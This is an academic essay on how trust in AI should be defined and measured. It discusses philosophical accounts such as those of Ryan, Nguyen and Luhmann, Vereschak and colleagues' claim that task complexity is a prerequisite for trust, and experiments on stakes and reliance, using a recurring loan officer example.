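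Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) makes the most detailed case against trusting AI. It responds to a European Commission expert group that wanted people to be able to trust AI, including the technology itself. Ryan breaks trust between people into five parts. Someone who trusts another person is confident that the other will do something, believes they are competent to do it, is vulnerable to what they do, may feel betrayed if they fail, and thinks they act out of good will or a commitment to the relationship. Ryan argues that AI can satisfy the first three conditions but not the last two, because it doesn't feel anything towards the people who use it and nobody can properly hold it responsible.

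Some theorists define trust by confidence, competence and vulnerability alone, and treat it as a rational prediction. Ryan argues that this is only reliance. He uses an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well purely because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but it would be strange to say that they trust him. Ryan also cites the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines a robot chauffeur that will not run a red light on the way to hospital. Tavani says that he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal because its programming left it no alternative.

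Ryan also has a practical worry that if people see the machine as having broken their trust, its makers can more easily escape blame. He would rather say that people rely on an auction website to work and trust the company that runs it.

The employer is a strong case, but it may not prove as much as Ryan needs. The employer's motives matter partly because they predict what he will do if the sanctions disappear. The loan officer has a similar worry about her system, which may do well on last year's applicants and badly in a recession, and she can investigate that without asking whether it cares about her. But the system can't take her interests seriously for their own sake, which people also want from a colleague. If trust requires that, Ryan is right that she can't trust the system. He mostly assumes that it does, though, by making betrayal part of the definition.

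The worry about blame doesn't depend on the definition of trust. A bank's customers could say they trust its system and still sue the bank. Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. His claims about feeling and responsibility might apply just as well to general-purpose chatbots, but users have more reason to doubt them there, because chatbots converse with people and often sound caring.

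### Replies on behalf of trusting machines

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people can trust objects as well as other agents. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) he describes a form of trust in which a person relies on something and has stopped asking whether it is reliable. A climber who trusts her rope has put that question out of her mind so that she can think about the climb. People trust search engines and online calendars in the same way. On Nguyen's account, they make these things part of how they think and act, so a phone can betray them much as their own memory can.

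This takes away Ryan's best evidence, that betrayal makes no sense between a person and a tool. It also fits some loan officers well, such as one who stopped checking the system's reasons long ago. However, Nguyen's definition of trust differs greatly from Mayer's and is closer to what Mayer and colleagues, following Luhmann, call confidence. Under Nguyen's definition, an officer who considers on every file that the system could fail her hasn't started to trust it. Both definitions describe something real, and a study might well find more trust under one and less under the other.

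Other replies change what the term "trust" is used for. Everett and colleagues report the charge that trust in AI is "conceptual nonsense". Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces the objection to the premise that trust requires a human. *Keep Trusting* proposes keeping the notion of trustworthy AI for the ethically relevant and value-laden aspects of how people design and use AI systems. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, finds both rational and motive-based accounts hard to apply to AI and offers a pragmatic alternative. *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* accepts the philosophers' point about moral trust, which involves judging the other party to be a responsible or accountable agent, but argues that AI doesn't need to be trustworthy in that way.

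Everett and colleagues describe a 2026 preprint by Landes, Claessens and Everett in which participants accepted "I trust the AI" as a sensible remark, but not "I trust the moon" or "I trust the number five". The finding undermines the claim that the phrase is simply a misuse of words. It doesn't show that people see AI as a partner with good will, because AI also differs from the moon and the number five in doing things for people, and people talk quite naturally about trusting a rope or a car's brakes. But Landes, Claessens and Everett go further and say that people think AI can have good intentions, and other evidence supports them. For example, people conform to the moral judgements of AI avatars in virtual reality much as they do to those of other humans.

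Ryan could accept all of this and call it misplaced trust, because his claim is about what a machine can be, while the experiments are about how people treat machines. Everett and colleagues also make this distinction, and it is enough to justify psychologists' use of the word. Psychologists can study people's trust in AI even if that trust is misplaced, just as they can study people's trust in horoscopes.

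### A chain with weak links

Everett and colleagues think "trust" can properly refer to a person's assessment of a system, her willingness to rely on it, or what she does. They arrange these in a chain adapted from Mayer's model, in which the system's properties affect her judgement of its trustworthiness, that judgement leads to an attitude of trust, and the attitude can lead to trusting behaviour.

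Each link can fail. People form impressions of AI from very little information, so they can misjudge a good system. Engineers sometimes try to correct this by showing a system's reasoning, but evidence that this increases trust is mixed. Two people who judge a system equally capable can trust it to different degrees, because some people trust more readily than others. People who say they trust a system may still avoid it because new technology makes them anxious or the risk seems too high, while others act on advice from an AI they call untrustworthy.

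People may also follow a machine for reasons that have little to do with trusting it. Everett and colleagues cite a study in which people were more likely to cheat in a die-rolling task when they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. In a simulated drone strike, people who had an AI's help felt less responsible for their decisions. A loan officer might follow the system mainly so that she can point to its recommendation if a loan goes bad. In the bank's records, this would look like trust, but it would depend on what the system does for her career and very little on whether she thinks it is right.

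Everett and colleagues define trusting behaviour as behaviour that reflects a trusting attitude. They then say that people who see an AI as untrustworthy can still show trusting behaviour by changing their minds in response to its advice, which contradicts their definition. "Reliance" would be a better word, because it implies nothing about the attitude behind the act. Everett and colleagues also define the attitude as a willingness to rely, which combines the two things that Wisniewski and colleagues most wanted to separate.

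Their distinction between performance trust and moral trust is more useful. *Performance trust* is trust that a system is reliable and capable, while *moral trust* is trust that it is ethical and sincere. The loan officer might think that the system predicts repayment very well but treats applicants from poor neighbourhoods unfairly. She would then have a lot of performance trust and little moral trust, and asking her only whether she trusts the system would miss this difference.

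Everett and colleagues cite a preprint on 20 AI systems in which performance trust and moral trust both predicted overall trust, but performance mattered more for Google Maps and morality more for autonomous killer drones. Moral trust in this sense only requires people to judge the AI as if it were a moral agent, whether or not it is one. *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* uses the same phrase for trust in a real moral agent, so the two works can disagree about whether moral trust in AI is ever correct while agreeing about what users feel.

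### Where the accounts really part

The accounts disagree less about stakes than their wording suggests. Mayer, Baier, Ryan and Jacovi all include vulnerability. Everett and colleagues define the attitude of trust by uncertainty alone, so by their definition a trainee officer working on invented files could trust the system, while Vereschak and colleagues would say she has confidence in it rather than trust. The accounts also disagree, less obviously, about whether the person has to notice the danger. Jacovi and colleagues say she must, while Baier allows for unconscious trust and observes that people often recognise their trust only after someone has abused it.

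Philosophers and most experimenters disagree about whether trust depends on the trusted party's motive, but this often makes little difference to a single experiment. Baier could read a study of "trust" in a loan system as a study of reliance and expected reliability without changing any of the numbers. The disagreement matters much more when researchers compare an AI adviser with a human one. People who say they trust the human more may be counting the human's good will, which they don't expect from the machine. In that case, the two ratings don't measure the same thing.

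Kelsall (2024), in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, reports that philosophers commonly see trust as a hybrid of an attitude and an action, where the action is a special form of reliance. This view is closer to the behavioural tradition than one might expect, though Kelsall rejects the reliance part. A loan officer who admires the system but never lets it affect a loan trusts it according to Lee and See, but not according to the hybrid view.

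The accounts also differ on how closely trust is tied to a task. For Baier, and for Jacovi and colleagues, a person always trusts someone or something with a particular thing. Lee and See mention only the person's goals. Everett and colleagues think the question "Do people trust AI?" should become "Trust which AI to do what?", and they cite a survey of 48,340 people who were more willing to trust AI in healthcare than in human resources. For Jacovi and colleagues, trust also depends on how hard the task is for the person. If she already knows the answer, she doesn't depend on the AI and has nothing to trust it with. A loan officer who can decide a small bakery loan at a glance would therefore not be trusting the system on that file, even if she thinks highly of it. But Jacovi and colleagues allow that even an easy task may call for trust if the loan is very large.

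## The case for and against task complexity as a condition of trust

Trust may require a hard task, because an easy one may leave a person with nothing to trust an AI with. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) proposed this requirement in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* after interviewing people who build AI systems and people affected by AI-assisted decisions. They call task complexity a *prerequisite* of trust, meaning that trust cannot exist without it. Three of the four researchers had also written the 2021 review behind the three-element account, so they were adding a condition to their own theory.

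### The interviews

Vereschak and colleagues interviewed seven AI practitioners, who design, develop or deploy AI systems, and seven decision subjects. They wanted people with experience of systems in real use that support risky decisions, in areas such as health, law and finance. They recruited through colleagues and friends, people those contacts suggested, and announcements at events and on social media. Of the 14 practitioners they approached, five didn't reply and two had no time. The other seven worked for different companies in Europe and Oceania. The decision subjects all lived in Europe. Five had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to a service.

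Each interview lasted about 50 minutes and followed a guide of eight questions. The researchers asked everyone to define trust between people and AI in their own words, and then trustworthy AI. They also asked practitioners how they tried to establish trust in their systems, and decision subjects whether they had ever trusted AI too much or too little. Follow-up questions explored people's stories and whether a factor they had named always affects trust.

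Two of the researchers separately read all the transcripts, highlighted phrases, and gave each one a code, a short label for its main message. They then compared their lists, discussed the phrases that only one of them had highlighted, and refined the codes over three rounds before grouping them into themes. This method, inductive thematic analysis, draws its categories from what people said rather than from theory.

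Five of the 14 interviewees brought up complexity, four of them practitioners. Two of the practitioners described a complex task as one where a person can't determine how good the AI's recommendation is and so has many doubts about the final decision. The only decision subject among the five, an engineer who had applied for a job, gave data analysis as an example of a complex task, because people find it very hard to do the calculations and test the system. A research manager thought long-term decisions seem more complex. Another practitioner described trust as a shortcut for times when "you can't evaluate everything".

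### What fourteen interviews can show

Only five of the 14 interviewees mentioned complexity, but the definition questions were open, so the other nine may not have thought of it. A single interviewee can point out a condition that theorists have missed, and whether to accept that condition then depends on the argument for it rather than on how many interviewees mentioned it.

In the quotations that Vereschak and colleagues give, people connect trust with complexity, but none of the five says that trust is impossible in a simple task. Someone who trusts an AI because she can't evaluate everything might also trust it, perhaps less noticeably, when she can. "Prerequisite" is the researchers' interpretation. It's a natural one, since these remarks came up when people were defining trust, but it goes beyond what they said.

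The choice of interviewees also limits the finding. The argument for complexity is mainly about users, who must decide whether to follow a recommendation. The study deliberately excluded them because most earlier research had looked only at users. The practitioners were therefore describing users from the outside, and the decision subjects had received decisions rather than recommendations.

Some of the practitioners may also have known the academic theory. The two research managers who raised complexity had backgrounds in human-computer interaction and in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and Lee and See's article is standard reading in both fields. Vereschak and colleagues found it unexpected that interviewees named vulnerability and positive expectations just as theorists do, but this is less surprising if some of them had read the theorists. The finding on complexity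 is stronger in one respect. Complexity isn't one of the three elements in the 2021 review, so the coders are less likely to have found it because they were looking for it.

Interviewees could answer in French or German instead of English, and some may have done so. French uses one word, *confiance*, for both trust and confidence, which complicates a study of where trust begins.

### From an easy file to no trust

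Suppose a woman with £80,000 in savings asks her bank for a loan of £2,000. The loan officer can see at once that the bank should approve it, so she can judge the AI system's recommendation by comparing it with her own answer. If the system recommends refusal, the officer overrules it. She never has to choose between an opinion she is unsure of and advice she can't assess, so her decision doesn't depend on trusting the system.

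With the baker's file, however, the officer leans towards refusing the loan, the system recommends approving it, and she can't tell which is right. Vereschak and colleagues observe that a person in this position can rely on how much she trusts the system when deciding whether to keep her own opinion.

They describe trust as arising from this conflict between the person's opinion and the recommendation, but their argument doesn't need the conflict. An officer who has never seen a bakery's accounts may have no opinion that could differ from the recommendation, yet she depends on the system more than a colleague who half disagrees with it does. Trust can arise in both cases because neither officer can tell whether the recommendation is good.

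A more serious problem is that trust can exist without affecting a decision. If trust is an attitude, an officer who has trusted the system for a year still trusts it during the thirty seconds she spends on an easy file, even though her trust makes no difference to that decision. The argument then shows only that trust needs a hard task to affect a decision, not that it needs one to exist. Defenders could reply that trust always concerns a particular file, and that on this file the officer knows the answer and doesn't trust anyone for it. Jacovi and colleagues could say this, because they tie trust to a particular contract. The reply is harder to make from Lee and See's definition, which the 2021 review starts from, because that definition mentions only the person's goals.

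Older theory gives the proposal some support. In a 1968 book, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whose distinction between confidence and trust Mayer and colleagues adopted, described trust as a mechanism for reducing social complexity. The future holds more possibilities than anyone can consider, partly because other people are free to do things that nobody foresees. A person who trusts acts as if most of the bad possibilities won't happen. The loan officer could worry that the model's data is out of date, that somebody has tampered with it, or that the baker has forged his accounts, but she would never finish a file if she investigated every such possibility.

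Lee and See similarly argue that trust guides reliance on automation when the automation is too complex to understand fully in practice, and when a situation calls for behaviour that no procedure can specify in advance. They draw on research on organisations, where trust replaces supervision once managers can no longer watch the work directly. They add that trust tends to be less important in stable organisations that run on fixed procedures.

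Both theories explain why trust is useful in complex situations, but this doesn't make complexity a prerequisite, since people can also trust in simple ones. Lee and See write that trust is "less important" in simple settings, not that it is absent, and they leave complexity out of their definition.

The two theories also place the complexity outside the task. Luhmann places it in the social world, which remains complex even when a loan file is easy to assess, while Lee and See place it mostly in the automation. If a model with a billion parameters recommends approving the £2,000 loan, the officer can see that this is right without understanding anything about the model.

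### Too much information or too little expertise

Vereschak and colleagues acknowledge that "complexity" is ambiguous. A task can be complex because it involves more information than a person can process, or because the person lacks expertise.

Suppose one applicant sends 400 pages of bank statements. The officer would understand any page she read, but reading them all would take a week. Another applicant sends a two-page valuation of a patent for a new kind of oven. The officer can read it in five minutes but has no idea whether the figure is sensible. More time or a better search tool would solve her problem with the statements, but for the patent she needs training or a colleague who knows about ovens.

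Vereschak and colleagues include two kinds of expertise, in the subject of the decision and in AI. Which kind people have affects what they can check and what they have to take on trust. An experienced loan officer who knows nothing about machine learning can often judge whether a particular recommendation makes sense. An engineer who knows nothing about lending can't do that, but she can test how often the model was right about last year's loans.

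### Wood's measure of complexity

Researchers define complexity more exactly, without reference to expertise. Wood (1986), in *Task complexity*, breaks every task into *products*, *acts* and *information cues*. The product is what the task is meant to yield, such as a loan decision. The acts are what somebody must do to produce it, and the cues are the information they use in doing so. Wood then defines three kinds of complexity.

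*Component complexity* is the number of cues, added up over all the acts. If act *i* requires *W*ᵢ cues and the task has *n* acts, then

$$TC_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i$$

and a task with several subtasks adds up the totals for each.

*Coordinative complexity* depends on how far the acts have to follow a particular order. If *r*ᵢ is the number of other acts that have to come before act *i*, then

$$TC_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

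*Dynamic complexity* is the amount by which the other two change while the person is working. It compares each period *f* with the next one and adds up the differences:

$$TC_3 = \sum_{f} \left( |TC_1(f+1) - TC_1(f)| + |TC_2(f+1) - TC_2(f)| \right)$$

Suppose the bank requires the loan officer to record her own view of the baker's file before she sees the recommendation. She bases it on six cues: his turnover, savings, debts, missed payments, years in the trade and loan size. She then reads the recommendation and the estimated chance of repayment, checks how much the branch may still lend this month, and decides.

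| Act | Cues | Acts that must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Form a first view | 6 | 0 |
| Read the recommendation | 2 | 1 |
| Make the final decision | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 3 |

The file has a component complexity of 9 and a coordinative complexity of 3. If nothing changes while she works, its dynamic complexity is 0. If the baker sends two more figures halfway through, say the rent on his shop and a quote for an oven, component complexity rises from 9 to 11 and dynamic complexity is 2.

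Researchers adapt Wood's scheme in different ways. *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) applies it to 127 articles on decisions that people make with AI. In one example, people predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The defendant's profile has seven features and the model's prediction is an eighth cue, so component complexity is 8. For coordinative complexity, the paper counts the task's three steps, whereas Wood counts the dependencies between steps. Both methods give 3 for the baker's file. But if the bank let the officer read the recommendation before forming her own view, one dependency would disappear, and Wood's count would fall to 2 while the number of steps stayed at 3.

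Researchers also don't agree on how to combine the three numbers. Salimzadeh and colleagues keep them separate because it isn't clear how they relate. *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026) combines them in a points system with caps and fixed weights, which would give the baker's file a score of about 7.5. Such scores can be compared within one study but not with results from studies that keep the numbers separate.

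Salimzadeh and colleagues stress that complexity in this sense doesn't depend on who does the task. The 400 pages of statements therefore score very high and the patent valuation very low, although the officer is less able to value the patent. The researchers found the same mismatch in published experiments, where a clinical decision about a child and a prediction about nutrition had equal component complexity, but only the clinical decision required extensive expert knowledge.

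The difference between Wood's notion of complexity and the interviewees' is even clearer when the AI explains its recommendations. Salimzadeh and colleagues count an explanation as one or more extra cues, since the person has to process it too. If the bank adds a one-line reason to each recommendation, the baker's file becomes more complex, with 10 cues or more. But a good reason also makes the recommendation easier for the officer to judge. If complexity is a condition of trust, adding the reason makes the task meet that condition more fully on Wood's notion and less fully on the interviewees'.

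*A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, a paper from education research, offers a notion of complexity that fits the interviews better. The complexity a learner experiences, on this view, depends both on how many pieces of information interact and on what the learner already knows. For instance, a trainee might see twelve monthly sales figures where an experienced officer sees one familiar pattern, a shop that does well at Christmas. This notion covers both too much information and too little expertise, but it makes complexity depend on the person as well as the task, so "task complexity" is a slightly misleading name for it.

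### Prerequisite or factor

Most research treats the kind of task as a factor that raises or lowers trust. Vereschak and colleagues themselves report that Glikson and Woolley's review of experiments lists task characteristics among the main factors, along with others such as transparency and reliability. If complexity is a factor, people will trust an AI to some degree on even the simplest task, whereas if it is a prerequisite, there is no trust to measure on such tasks.

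Trust ratings alone can't settle whether task complexity is a prerequisite for trust. A loan officer asked to rate her trust in the system on obviously safe loans will probably give a high rating. Defenders of the prerequisite would say she is reporting something else, such as confidence, and her rating is consistent with that. The same is true of vulnerability, which the 2021 review also treats as a prerequisite.

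Complexity is harder to use as a condition than vulnerability. A person can have nothing to lose, but every decision task has some complexity in Wood's sense, because it involves at least one act and one cue. If any amount of complexity is enough, the condition excludes no decision tasks. Otherwise it needs a threshold, and Vereschak and colleagues don't propose one. Salimzadeh and colleagues divide component complexity into low (fewer than five cues), medium and high (more than nine), but they took these boundaries from research on short-term memory capacity, and it seems unlikely that trust becomes possible only at the fifth cue.

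Vereschak and colleagues also move towards treating complexity as a factor that affects trust. They recommend studying how much it contributes to trust at different levels, and they mention the type of task as an influence on trust when discussing their study's limits. Complexity could be both a factor and a condition, but someone would still have to show that trust can't exist without some complexity.

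### Solving and checking

Two of the interviewees called a task complex when a person can't judge the quality of the recommendation. This suggests that the condition for trust is how hard an answer is to check, rather than how hard it is to find. Checking an answer can be much easier or much harder than finding one.

Some tasks are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding one missed payment in the 400 pages of bank statements could take the officer days, but if the system gives her the page number, she can confirm it in seconds. Similarly, a computer may take hours to find a staff rota that gives everyone enough rest, but anyone can check whether the finished rota does. Checking that no *better* rota exists would be far harder, so whether a person can check an answer depends on exactly what is claimed for it.

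Tasks that only require finding information tend to be easier to check than tasks that require a choice. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts tasks in which people locate particular values with tasks in which they compare, combine and sometimes calculate before choosing an action. A factory manager can check a reported temperature against a gauge, but can't check a recommendation to stop the machine that way.

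Other tasks are easy to do but impossible for a particular person to check. Suppose the system reports that an applicant's account at another bank was overdrawn on 3 March. Anyone with access to the account could look this up in a moment, and by Wood's measure the task would have one act and one cue, which is about as simple as a task can be. But the officer has no access, so if she lets the report influence her decision, she has to take it on trust.

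These examples suggest that task difficulty isn't what makes room for trust. Later researchers seem to have read the interview finding this way. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) describe task complexity as a situation where a user can't evaluate the AI's response and has to rely on trust. In their experiment, with 15 people and a chatbot that gave security advice, such a situation didn't always produce trust. One participant who had never configured a firewall followed the chatbot's instructions with "little confidence in their correctness".

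Inability to check is still slightly too strong a condition for trust, because people often trust when they could check, as Mayer and colleagues' definition allows. Nguyen's climber, for example, could inspect her rope before every move. One of the decision subjects in the interviews pointed out that checking is often possible but takes too long, since people with enough time to go through an AI's explanations "would have made the decision themselves".

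A better condition is that the person hasn't checked, whether because she can't, because it would take too long, or because she doesn't think she needs to. This explains why the easy file doesn't require trust, since the officer can check the £2,000 loan just by looking at it. It also explains why checking is in tension with trust. If she goes through the whole file again to make sure the recommendation is right, she doesn't trust the system very much on that file, and once she has finished, she no longer needs to trust it.

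### Whether vulnerability already covers it

If the real condition is that the advice is unchecked, the three-element account may not need a fourth element. In that account, a person is vulnerable only if the possible loss depends on what the system does. The bank could still lose money on the £2,000 loan, because the customer might gamble away her savings next week. But that loss doesn't depend on the system, since the officer would approve the loan whatever it recommended. The officer isn't vulnerable to the system on this loan, so the account already implies that she isn't trusting it.

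The officer's uncertainty about whether the applicant will repay is easy to confuse with uncertainty about whether the recommendation is good. An officer who is an excellent judge of bakeries can be sure that a file deserves approval while knowing that one such loan in twenty goes bad. She doesn't need to trust the system, because she is uncertain about repayment but not about the system's advice.

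Vereschak and colleagues use both a strict and a loose reading of vulnerability. When they summarise earlier theory, they refer to people's vulnerability to the actions of the AI system, but when they report the interviews, they refer to the "perceived risk associated with a decision". On the loose reading, the excellent judge of bakeries is vulnerable because her decision is risky. If she also expects the system to do well, the account implies that she trusts it on a file she has already settled for herself, unless an extra condition is added. The strict reading rules out this case without an extra condition.

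The strict reading also handles decision subjects better than a complexity condition does. The woman with £80,000 in savings can see as clearly as the officer that she deserves her loan. If complexity were a prerequisite, she couldn't trust the system with her application, since she knows the right answer. But knowing what the system *should* recommend doesn't tell her what it *will* recommend, and if the officer habitually accepts its recommendations, her loan depends on them. She has something to lose and may well expect the system to get her case right, so it seems natural to say that she trusts it. Vereschak and colleagues mean their argument to cover decision subjects as well as users, but it only works for someone who sees the recommendation and can overrule it.

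Complexity may still have seemed essential to the interviewees because complex decisions in ordinary life tend to be risky. Salimzadeh and colleagues found that more than 93 per cent of the least complex tasks in their sample had low stakes and needed no expert knowledge, while highly complex tasks generally involved more risk. Some theories also include part of this overlap in their definition of complexity. Campbell's framework, one of the four in *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models*, counts uncertainty as a source of complexity.

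The proposal is still useful as a warning to experimenters, who often create vulnerability by paying participants for correct answers. If the answers are obvious, nothing the system does can make participants lose that payment.

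## Whether trust needs something at stake, and how it differs from confidence

Most accounts of trust agree that a person can trust only when she has something to lose, but they agree less about confidence. In the three-element account, confidence means expecting the system to do well when nothing is at stake. For Luhmann, it means never considering an alternative, however much is at stake.

### Stakes or alternatives

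Luhmann's *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (1988, electronic edition 2000) distinguishes trust from confidence by whether a person knowingly chooses to take a risk. A woman on a Sunday walk expects that no car will leave the road and hit her. She could die if she is wrong, but she doesn't think about it, partly because such accidents are rare and partly because she wouldn't know what else to do. Luhmann calls this confidence. Parents who hire a babysitter could stay at home instead. If they go out knowing that the evening might end badly, they trust the babysitter.

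Luhmann also thinks that trust requires the possible damage to be greater than the advantage the person is after, since otherwise she would only be making a sensible calculation. When her expectation fails, a confident person blames something outside herself, while a trusting person has to consider that she chose badly, and may regret it.

In an example from the 2021 review by Vereschak and colleagues, a patient's confidence turns into trust when his illness becomes dangerous. He then has more to lose and also starts to consider alternatives, so the example can't show which change turned his confidence into trust. The case of a gravely ill patient who takes whatever his doctor prescribes without considering alternatives would separate the two changes. Luhmann thought that going to the doctor could be seen either as unavoidable confidence in the medical system or as a risky choice.

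The two accounts also differ on the loan case. An officer who has used the bank's system for three years approves a £60,000 loan for a bakery because the system recommends it, without considering overruling it. If the loan goes bad, she may lose her job. On the three-element account she trusts the system, because she is vulnerable and expects it to help her. Luhmann would call her merely confident, because she hasn't considered the alternative. A trainee working on invented files has nothing to lose, but she thinks hard about rejecting each recommendation before she accepts it. Her attitude is confidence on the three-element account. For Luhmann it is neither trust nor confidence, because she has considered the alternative and has no damage to fear.

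| | The officer considers overruling the system | Overruling never crosses her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Real loans | Trust on both accounts | Trust on the three-element account, confidence for Luhmann |
| Invented files | Confidence on the three-element account, neither for Luhmann | Confidence on both accounts |

The three-element version is more convenient for experimenters, because they can control whether participants have anything to lose but not what they think about. But Luhmann's version identifies a risk that managers should worry about. The officer who has stopped considering alternatives is the one most likely to approve a bad loan because the system approved it. Short experiments probably produce few people like her, since they usually ask participants to accept or reject a recommendation, which reminds them of the alternative every time. An experiment with real stakes could therefore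 measure trust in Luhmann's sense among people whose trust would turn into confidence after a year in the job.

His distinction also suggests a rough test. After a bad loan, a researcher could ask the officer what went wrong. "The system missed it" would suggest that she had confidence in the system, while "I shouldn't have gone along with it" would suggest that she trusted it. The test isn't very reliable, because an officer whose manager is looking for someone to blame has good reason to blame the system whatever she thought at the time.

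In *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics*, Dechant, Poeller and colleagues (2023) adopted the three elements and the idea that an expectation without vulnerability is confidence, but then described confidence as a person's security about her own decision, which is self-confidence. They asked 146 people to judge whether tweets were offensive, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right either 90 or 60 per cent of the time. After each tweet, participants rated their trust in the AI and their confidence in their decision. People who gave higher ratings on either scale tended to move the mouse faster and along a shorter path, although the ratings explained little of the variation in mouse movement.

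The pair of ratings makes sense for trust and self-confidence, but not for trust and confidence as the 2021 review defines them. A participant either has something to lose on a tweet or doesn't, so by those definitions she can't have both attitudes towards the same suggestion. A reader who accepts the paper's definitions could easily conclude that trust and confidence in the AI have similar effects on behaviour, but the study didn't compare the two.

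### How experimenters created stakes up to 2021

In their 2021 review of 83 papers, Vereschak and colleagues found 12 with no element of vulnerability. Of the 65 quantitative studies, 20 gave participants something real to lose or gain and 48 used virtual outcomes, so at least three must have used both.

Money was the most common real outcome, used in 12 studies. Three studies made participants wait a few seconds after each wrong decision, which soon becomes annoying, and two used wasted effort, such as working on a puzzle for a long time and then losing. Among the virtual outcomes, 29 studies used harm to the participant's character, such as a car crash, 11 used game points, and 9 used harm to other people in the story.

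Eight of the 12 studies that used money paid a bonus for good performance and took nothing away for mistakes. This is a problem for the three-element account, which describes a patient who thinks he can only gain as confident rather than trusting. A participant who starts with nothing and might win £2 is in much the same position. She may see missing out on the £2 as a loss if she was counting on it, but the researchers would have to ask her to find out. If participants don't see it as a loss, even some of the studies with real outcomes may have measured confidence rather than trust.

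Virtual outcomes have the opposite problem, because the harm in the story can be enormous while the participant is in no danger. Vereschak and colleagues cite evidence from experimental economics that people behave more realistically in an immersive virtual world. But participants know that researchers aren't allowed to hurt them. In one study, participants rated the credibility of a simulated emergency evacuation at 1.5 out of 7.

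These counts cover work published up to the beginning of 2021. They show how researchers created stakes, but not whether the stakes made any difference. Testing that requires an experiment that varies the stakes.

### What happens when the stakes go up

Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, built a medical task that anyone can learn. Participants looked at "X-rays" of invented creatures made of eight blocks and decided whether each had a bone disease, which required at least two symptoms. They judged 40 images alone and then again with an AI's diagnoses, which were right for 28 images and wrong for 12.

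Johnson randomly assigned people to low or raised stakes. The low-stakes group heard that the disease was mild and that they would get a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if they got fewer than 75 per cent right. The raised-stakes group heard that the disease was life-threatening and that their bonus was £4.50, which would shrink if they got fewer than 90 per cent right and disappear at 75 per cent. Everybody received £4.50 in the end. Of the 60 people recruited, 52 remained after exclusions, 24 with low stakes and 28 with raised stakes.

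Johnson expected people with more to lose to check the AI more carefully, follow less of its wrong advice and trust it less. They did take longer over their decisions with the AI (d = 0.44, a medium effect), but they gave the wrong answer more often when the AI was wrong (r = 0.27, a small to medium effect) and were no more accurate overall. The median trust rating was 3.38 in both groups (p = .23).

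The bonus rules make the behaviour more surprising. A person who copied the AI every time would have got 70 per cent right, earning about £1 in the low-stakes group but nothing in the raised-stakes group. Yet the raised-stakes group copied more of the AI's mistakes. Johnson suggests that people who couldn't verify their own judgement gave way to the AI under pressure, perhaps to share the responsibility.

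The stakes appear to have changed behaviour without changing the attitude, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the groups didn't differ in how important they said the diagnoses were (the median was 5 out of 5 in both), so either the scale had no room to show a difference or the low-stakes group already cared as much as the others. Second, the effect on behaviour is fragile. When Johnson looked only at images that the participant had judged correctly alone and the AI got wrong, the raised-stakes group kept their correct answer less often (a median of 33 against 42 per cent), but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = .054).

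A larger study, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), found smaller effects of money. Its 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and could change each answer after seeing the AI's advice. Everyone went through three conditions in random order, with eight reviews in each. In the baseline condition they earned $0.50 for each correct answer. In the payment condition they also lost $0.80 for each wrong one. In the time condition they earned the $0.50 only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

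The payment condition happens to meet Luhmann's requirement that the possible damage be greater than the advantage. People usually get about 55 per cent of these reviews right. At that rate, a participant would on average gain about 28 cents a review in the baseline condition and lose about 9 cents in the payment condition.

Participants who stood to lose money took 40 per cent longer over their first judgement and 10 per cent longer to consider the advice. This did little to improve their decisions. The rate at which people kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong fell by 6 per cent among those who saw no explanation of the advice and by 8 per cent among those who saw an explanation written by a chatbot. It stayed the same among those who saw the review's important words highlighted. The time limit had a stronger effect. People rushed, using about 20 of their 30 seconds, and some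 said they simply went with the AI.

Haduong and Smith's study is good evidence that stakes affect behaviour a little, but it doesn't show whether the threat of losing money changed anyone's trust. They asked about trust in the adviser only once, after participants had been through all three conditions, and they deliberately gave no feedback during the task so that trust would stay constant.

In one driving study, the stakes changed along with the driving conditions and the car's behaviour. For *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a simulator with a car that drove itself but could need them to take over. The first drive was sunny and the car behaved well. In the second, there was heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told drivers that half their pay depended on how well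 they drove, though everyone received full pay, as in Johnson's study. Eight times during each drive, a voice asked how much they trusted the system, from 1 to 7. In the second drive they reported less trust, watched the road more and took manual control more often.

The study shows that drivers respond sensibly to a combination of bad weather, bad steering and money, but not how much the money contributed. The swerving car was riskier, but it also drove worse, so participants may have trusted it less because they had seen it make mistakes. That would have been reasonable even with nothing to lose. Many people would also expect sensors to work less well in the rain. Everybody took the low-risk drive first, and the order could have affected their trust too.

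A related study of automated driving, *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), gave people information about risk before they met the driving scenario. Those who received low-risk information trusted the vehicle more than a control group did (p < .001). But such information can change both how well people expect a car to perform and what they think they might lose. If a bank told its officers that few of the system's recommendations lead to bad loans, their trust ratings would probably go up. The officers would expect the system to perform better, but each bad loan would cost as much as before.

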